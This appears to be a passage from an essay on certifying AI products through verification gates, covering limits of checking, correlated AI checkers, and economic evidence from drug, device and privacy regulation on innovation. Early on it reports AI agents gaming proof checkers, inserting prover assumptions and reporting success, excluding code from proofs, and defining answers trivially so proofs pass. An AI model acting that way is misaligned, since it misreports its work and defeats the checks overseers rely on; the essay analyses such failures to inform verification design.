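Hopes that verification will take little effort depend on checking work being easier than doing it, which is true of formal proofs but not of everything. Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. But a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, and someone who sees only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The conjecture that P ≠ NP doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because the problems in NP are by definition ones whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

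The usual reply is that a verifier can demand evidence along with the answer. If the producer supplies a number's two prime factors, anyone can check that they are prime and multiply them to get the number. Proof-carrying code relies on the same idea. A gate could likewise reject any product whose developer doesn't supply easily checked evidence.

Such evidence is easiest to give for a claim that something exists. A hacker can show that a program has a flaw by exploiting it. The claim that a program has no flaws covers every possible input, so examples alone cannot establish it. A proof can, but only for the kinds of flaws that the specification rules out. Legal advice contains many claims that something is absent, for example that a contract has no ruinous clause or that the adviser has left out nothing important.

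Checking also becomes less reliable when the producer keeps trying until something passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 5 percent of bad answers. If a laboratory submits 100 bad answers and the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99 percent. Training a model against the verifier has a similar effect, because the training rewards whatever passes.

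Even a proof checker needs protection from this. An agent in Philipp's project couldn't prove some required properties, so it inserted commands that made the prover assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead.

Ye and colleagues found a subtler trick in a program that finds shortest paths. For the proof, the agent defined the program's answer as whatever the correct answer is, so correctness was trivial to prove. It then attached an ordinary algorithm to compute the actual answers. That algorithm matched the original's results on 20,440 test cases, so it was probably right, but the proof didn't cover it.

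### AI checkers and shared mistakes

Since people can't read everything AI produces, a gate would probably also use AI to verify it. Catalini and colleagues worry that AI checkers will share the blind spots of the systems they check. Suppose an AI adviser is wrong 10 percent of the time and a checker misses a fifth of the errors, so 2 percent of the advice is wrong but passes. A second, equally good checker whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reduce this to 0.4 percent. If the second checker missed the same errors as the first, the figure would stay at 2 percent.

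Ye and colleagues' search for faulty specifications gives some evidence of overlap. Claude found 33 of the 38 known faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If their mistakes were independent, a standard estimate would put the true total at about 40, meaning both missed two faults. If they shared blind spots, the total could be much higher, but there is no way to tell from these counts how much higher. Other AI judges did worse, missing a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications in a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite.

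A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a checker that works differently from the system it checks. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. Connecting to OpenSSH exposed the faulty key because other people had written OpenSSH. Anthropic's *formalizing fermats last theorem* describes how a separate program confirmed that the AI had proved the standard statement of the theorem. For legal advice, the closest equivalents are court verdicts and lawyers who haven't seen the AI's answer.

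Dividing the work into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge, but the checker's errors accumulate. If a checker judges each step correctly 99 percent of the time and an argument has 40 steps, the chance that all 40 verdicts are right is only 67 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Legal advice, even when divided into steps, also includes an estimate of the chance of winning, which nobody can check by logic alone.

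Random sampling makes expensive human checks affordable. If a panel of nine lawyers costs $450 per answer, grading 300 of 10,000 answers would cost $135,000, or $13.50 per client. A panel that is right 95 percent of the time would reject about 15 of 300 good answers. The sample could therefore reveal an adviser that is wrong 20 percent of the time, but it could hardly distinguish a 1 percent error rate from 2 percent.

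Verdicts can reveal errors in the lawyers' forecasts as well as the AI's, and they accumulate faster for a popular AI than for any single lawyer. If 5 percent of 10,000 clients go to trial, there will be 500 verdicts, more than the 330 or so needed to tell the 40 percent forecast from the 55 percent one. A gate that banned the product until it had a record would prevent it from building one. To avoid this, a verifier could have the AI make sealed forecasts for cases that human lawyers are already handling, and compare them with the verdicts later. The developer would have to preserve the version that made the forecasts, since one model's record is weaker evidence about its successor.

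### Which judgment-heavy fields could become certifiable

These methods would help some fields much sooner than others. The following ranking is an untested inference from how soon the answers arrive, how many similar cases exist and whether experts agree on the result.

| Task | What a verifier could use | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing ordinary tax returns | Formal tax rules | Soon |
| Finding standard clauses in contracts | Contracts that lawyers have marked up | Soon |
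| Diagnosing common diseases | Diagnoses that later tests confirm | Soon |
| Forecasting lawsuits | Verdicts in similar cases | Within some years |
| Advising a frail patient on risky surgery | Survival and patients' reports | Only in part |
| Advising parents or peace negotiators | Very little | Not in the foreseeable future |

Tax returns come first because the law already supplies most of the specification, and Avni and colleagues have a working version of the calculation. Somebody else would have to confirm that the receipts are genuine, and a person would still have to settle disputed deductions. For clause finding and diagnosis, experts can settle the answers afterwards, often for thousands of cases. A certificate for diagnosis wouldn't cover the choice of treatment.

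Forecasts about lawsuits take longer to check, and most lawsuits settle before a verdict. A verifier could certify an AI's forecasts for common types of case, such as disputes over unpaid wages, well before it could do so for rare ones. The client would then know how far to trust the 40 or 55 percent, but her decision would also depend on how badly she needs the money now.

Peace negotiations are too few and too varied to provide a useful record. There are many parents, but they disagree about what a good childhood is, and the results of parenting take decades to appear.

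A record of outcomes can't determine whether an AI should have advised a patient to have risky surgery. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without the operation. Randomized trials can estimate the average difference for similar patients, and a verifier could check whether the AI reports those odds correctly. But the right advice also depends on the patient's preferences. One patient may accept a 10 percent risk of dying for a chance to walk again, while another with the same odds prefers to stay in a wheelchair, and both can be right.

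## Whether progress slows or moves elsewhere

A laboratory that can't get a certificate for its advice on surgery or parenting can drop the research and spend less, move the money to a field where products pass, or continue the research and use the results where the gate doesn't apply. Outsiders may struggle to tell which it has chosen. Suppose an industry spends 100 a year on research, 40 on mathematics and 60 on legal advice, and a gate then blocks most legal advice. These figures are invented.

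| Research spending | Before the gate | Companies spend less | Companies change fields | Companies avoid the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Legal advice for sale under the gate | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Legal advice for use outside the gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

An economist who sees only the first two rows can recognize a change of fields, because spending on mathematics doubles. The other two outcomes look identical, because in both, mathematics rises from 40 to 67 percent of visible research while spending on it stays the same. To tell them apart, the economist would need to know what companies spend on work that they never sell, or sell only abroad. Because AI spending is growing quickly, a loss would probably appear as slower growth than in a comparable industry without a gate.

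Even total spending can be misleading, because a company might keep its total the same but use 30% of it for testing. Something like this happened to American drug companies in the 1960s.

### New drugs after 1962

The closest precedent for a general gate on the quality of outputs is probably a 1962 change to US drug law. Since 1938, drug companies had needed to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required proof that the drug worked. Companies had introduced about 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but introduced only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

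In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this fall the law caused. He used data from before the law to relate the number of new drugs to measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions, and then predicted how many drugs would have appeared without the law. The prediction exceeded the actual number by enough for him to attribute the whole fall to the law.

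Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that this method attributes every change after 1962, except changes in demand, to the law. Chemists may already have found the easiest drugs, thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and safety tests were becoming more thorough anyway. FDA officials instead defended the law by arguing that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, but new drugs' share of all drug sales fell at least as steeply as their number, from 20 percent for those introduced in 1957–1961 to 5.5 percent for those introduced a decade later.

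Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had the same science and the same scare but didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and the late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. They estimate that the American rules multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total cost increase. They chose assumptions that would make this estimate too low. For example, they attributed none of Britain's decline to regulation, although British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America.

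American companies' research spending rose severalfold over the same period. The law didn't obviously reduce research, but it made the research yield fewer drugs. This is a good guide to what might happen to AI products that people can check only by following patients or clients for years, but not to what might happen to code, because tests of code cost almost nothing.

### Devices that moved to a lighter class

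Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some medical devices. On its own initiative, the agency moved 12 established types of device, including one kind of soft contact lens, from Class III, which generally requires clinical evidence, to Class II. In a survey of mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

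Before the change, inventors filed about eight patents a year for each device type, and companies submitted about one new device. Both numbers rose by 140 to 337 percent compared with device types that hadn't moved, depending on the comparison group. Later inventors also cited the new patents two to three times as often.

Patenting rose gradually, as it would if companies had started new research, but submissions jumped immediately. Rogers suggests that companies had already developed some of these devices but not submitted them, or were selling them in Europe under looser rules. In the latter case, part of the jump came from products that stricter rules had earlier pushed abroad.

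Rogers found no change in research on similar devices that stayed in their old class, so the extra work doesn't seem to have come from neighboring fields. Companies may still have cut unrelated projects to pay for it, but this is fairly strong evidence that a demanding gate can reduce research in a field. A light gate may matter much less. When the FDA moved other devices from Class II to Class I, which generally requires only registration, patenting rose by 62 percent, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison.

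Deaths and serious injuries didn't rise significantly after either change. But the FDA had picked devices that doctors had used for years and that had done relatively little harm, so the safety result is weak evidence about new AI models, whose faults people are still discovering. Small companies with little FDA experience responded most, and that result probably does apply to AI, because a gate with high fixed costs would burden a start-up more than OpenAI.

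### The French threshold of 50 employees

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as funding a works council and setting up a health and safety committee. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold. When demand for their exports grew, companies just below the threshold increased their innovation less than others did, presumably because success would have brought them to 50 employees.

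Aghion and colleagues fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and cut total innovation by 5.7 percent, which lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. They measured the drop below the threshold, but the 5.7 percent figure depends on the model. The lost patents were all for incremental improvements, because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway would rather do so with a big invention than end up just above it.

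These are labor rules, not tests that a product passes or fails, so we can infer almost nothing from the 5.7 percent figure about the effect of a verification gate. The threshold is more relevant. Illinois's audit law, for example, applies only to large developers of frontier models, so a company just below the limit might hold back a modest improvement to stay below it.

### Apps and new products under European privacy law

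The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits the personal data that companies can use, with large fines for violations. Many of the companies it affects make software. The GDPR isn't a verification gate either, because nobody inspects a product before it goes on sale.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, so the missing apps weren't just the bad ones. Using a market model, Janßen and colleagues predict that consumers will eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps.

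Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) doubt that the law was the main cause. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and its store lost 116,654 of them on a single day almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable fall, although developers there faced the same law. If the researchers are right, Google's own gate, rather than the law, removed many of the apps.

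Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had quit the business, but its results suggest that the effect is real, though probably much smaller than the headline figures.

Blind, Niebel and Rammer studied whether data protection rules changed the kind of innovation as well as the amount. Using yearly surveys of 6,190 German companies from 2011 to 2020, they compared companies that said the rules had affected their innovation with similar companies that reported no effect. The share of sales from products that were new to the company, but not to the market, rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from products new to the market fell by 0.9 points, a large drop given that affected companies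 averaged only about 2 percent. Total sales from new products didn't change significantly.

The study's weakness is that companies decided for themselves whether the law had affected them. Its result is also the reverse of the French one, in which only incremental innovation suffered. The reason may be that the French rules depend only on a company's size, while under privacy law the legal risk is greatest for a product unlike anything already on sale. An AI gate would probably resemble privacy law in this respect, since verifiers will have tests for familiar products first. It could therefore favor small improvements in every field, including mathematics and code.

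Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, offer a less favorable explanation for the rise in incremental products. Companies may have altered old products to comply with the law and counted the results as innovations. Their review accepts the Oxford criticism of the app study but still concludes that the law has significantly harmed European innovation.

Martin and von Grafenstein also describe one of the few studies of regulation's effect on AI research itself. After 2017, European companies filed 1.6 percent more patents for AI methods that need little data and 1.5 percent fewer for methods that need a lot. Their total AI patents fell by 1.1 percent. Both the change of direction and the loss are small, and the data end in 2021, before the boom in large language models.

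### The Porter hypothesis

Some economists expect regulation to increase innovation. In the early 1990s, Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules make companies look for improvements they had overlooked, and that the savings can exceed the cost of complying. Skeptics reply that companies trying to maximize profit would have found those savings without the rules.

There is good evidence that environmental rules increase research on whatever they regulate. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. Direct requirements may work better than prices, and a verification gate is more like a direct requirement. *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) cites studies in which green patents rose with non-market policies,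 which include emission limits, but not with market-based ones such as taxes.

It is much less clear whether the resulting innovation offsets the cost of complying with the rules. Cohen and Tubb (2018), who analyzed 103 publications in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, note that there is little consensus on how much of the cost it offsets. More green patents also don't necessarily mean more patents in total, since a carmaker may have moved engineers from gearboxes to exhaust filters. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the direction of innovation than for faster progress overall.

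Pollution rules also give engineers a number to reduce. A gate on code gives a laboratory a similar target, but a gate on advice to parents would not. The best evidence for a Porter effect in AI comes from a study that Martin and von Grafenstein cite. In that study, large American financial companies with more European business invested more in AI after the GDPR, perhaps because the law had forced them to organize their data. But the sample was only 11 companies, all of them rich. Martin and von Grafenstein add that much of the new privacy compliance software industry grew up in America, so Europe's rule seems to have created business elsewhere.

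### AI that a laboratory never sells

An AI model can be valuable to its developer without ever going on sale, whereas drugs, medical devices and apps usually earn money only when somebody outside the company uses them. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A gate that covered only products for sale wouldn't apply to this internal use.

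Internal use is probably the largest way around an AI gate, although nobody has measured it. It would reduce any fall in research spending, because a laboratory could still profit from a model that had failed the check or was waiting for a verdict. But a laboratory needs huge amounts of code and a great deal of help with AI research, and it has few lawsuits and no patients, so internal use would keep research on code worthwhile while doing little for legal or medical advice. This would add to the gate's tilt toward formal fields.

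Laboratories might also keep improving their best models at full speed while everyone else used older, certified ones. A regulator could extend the gate to internal use, but inspectors would then have to work out what a company was doing on its own computers.

### Open models, other countries and chatbots at home

Open-weight models are difficult to gate because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. On August 5, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the government's voluntary testing scheme would exclude such models. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a report that officials now planned to include them once they reached the frontier.

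If a compulsory gate exempted open models, customers could avoid it by switching to them. Banks and retailers already like being able to adapt these models and host them privately, according to PYMNTS. For now, they would have to accept a weaker model, and a developer that published its weights to avoid the gate would lose much of its income from selling access. Applying the gate to open models would not fully prevent people from getting around it, because users can remove a model's safeguards after it has passed and its developer has little ability to recall it.

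Companies can also take their products to other countries. Grabowski and colleagues report that after 1962, a growing share of drugs discovered in America went on sale in Britain first, or only there. The change took years, partly because American law made it hard to export a drug that the FDA was still reviewing. An AI company can offer its model abroad over the internet without building a factory.

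Privacy law gives some evidence that research moves too. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025) found that drug companies that had relied on European trial sites started fewer trials and enrolled fewer patients after GDPR took effect. Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, estimates that strict privacy laws in Europe, Japan and South Korea reduced research spending at large drug and biotechnology companies by about 39 percent after four years. The think tank ITIF (2025) reports that the drop was 63 percent at companies that couldn't shift work abroad and 27 percent at multinationals.

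The difference would make sense if multinationals had moved the affected work to other countries, but Koski didn't observe any moves. The 39 percent estimate also looks too high. Koski's background figures show drug research spending in Europe rose by 68 percent between 2010 and 2022, so the estimate presumably measures a shortfall against companies elsewhere growing faster.

Whether a verification gate would drive AI research abroad depends on what it covers. If it applied to any model used within a country, a laboratory couldn't avoid it by moving its researchers, just as a company can't escape the GDPR by moving its head office. The laboratory might instead release the product later in that country, as Tesla did with some driver-assistance features in Europe. If the gate applied only to models developed in the country, a laboratory could avoid it by moving its research abroad.

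Some people will bypass the gate without meaning to. The client with the $200,000 offer can describe her case to a general chatbot at home, as many people already do with their mental health. A gate on legal products would control what her lawyer buys but not the advice she gets first. The developer of a certified legal adviser might also have to compete with a free, unverified chatbot.

### A signature without a check

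A gate may let through AI work that a person has approved, much as the FDA exempts some software whose recommendations a doctor can review. This works only if the person checks the work. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $200 an hour and properly checking an AI-written memo takes two hours, or $400. Signing it unread takes five minutes, or about $17. If 2 percent of unread memos lead to claims that cost the lawyer $10,000 each, signing unread costs about $217 on average, which is still less than checking. A better AI increases the temptation to skip the check, because fewer mistakes mean fewer claims.

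The volume of work to review adds to the problem. Anthropic's filing also reports that in the third quarter of 2026, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so the engineers must be relying more on tests and other automatic checks, or reading less of it. That may be sensible for code, which has good tests, but a doctor who approved 45 times as many treatment plans would have nothing comparable to rely on. A regulator could find out whether reviewers were paying attention by slipping known errors into the work they review and counting how many they caught.

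### One training run for many fields

The same general-purpose model can write code, draft contracts and answer medical questions, so its developer saves little by giving up on one of these fields. For example, a hypothetical laboratory spends $1 billion to train a general model and $20 million to adapt it to each of ten fields. If a gate closes the market for legal advice, the laboratory can spend the $20 million for law elsewhere. It still needs the $1 billion model for the other nine fields, and that model will learn a lot of law from ordinary text anyway.

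This makes the gate's effect on direction smaller than it would be if each field needed its own model, but it also means that closing some fields can harm all the others. Suppose each field brings in $150 million after the cost of adapting the model to it. Ten fields bring in $1.5 billion, which easily covers the training. If the gate closes three, the remaining seven still bring in $1.05 billion, and the laboratory trains the same model. If it closes a fourth, the total falls to $900 million, which no longer pays for the model. A real laboratory would probably train a smaller model instead of none, and people in the six open fields would then get a worse product even though the gate didn't apply to them.

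A laboratory has much more control over what comes after general training. It decides which tasks to buy for reinforcement learning, whether to pay lawyers to grade answers, and whether to connect the model to court records. The results on transfer suggest that these choices matter a great deal, since more training on mathematics does little to improve an assistant's conversation. A verification gate could therefore leave a model's knowledge of law almost unchanged and still make it a noticeably worse legal adviser.

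### When each outcome would dominate

Whether a laboratory spends less or changes fields depends partly on where its money comes from. The invented laboratory had a fixed budget of 100, so it could only move money around. Now let it raise or return money freely, and suppose it spends on each field until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. With the same square-root returns, it spends

x = a² / 4

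on a field with payoff weight a. If a gate lowers the weight of legal advice by 10 percent, spending on legal advice falls by 19 percent, and spending on mathematics doesn't change at all. The money goes back to investors.

A general slowdown is most likely if the verification gate covers most of what laboratories sell, few products in any field pass it, and investors can move their money to other industries. Drug research after 1962 came close to this, although the number of new drugs fell and spending did not. Small companies with a single product would suffer first.

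Research is more likely to move to other fields if laboratories are short of good researchers or chips rather than money. A laboratory in that position will reassign whatever researchers and chips it frees from work on legal advice to its next best project. The shift would be larger if pass rates differed widely between fields and if laboratories spent most of their money after general training. It would also require a gate that applied to both open and closed models, wherever the customers were.

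Development would mostly move to uncertified uses if they paid almost as well as certified ones. This looks like the most likely first response from the largest laboratories in late 2026, because they can use their best models themselves, sell them in other countries, and rely on customers' employees to sign off on the results. A start-up that sells only medical advice has no such use for its own product, so it would have to find a country without the gate, switch to something easier to certify, or close.
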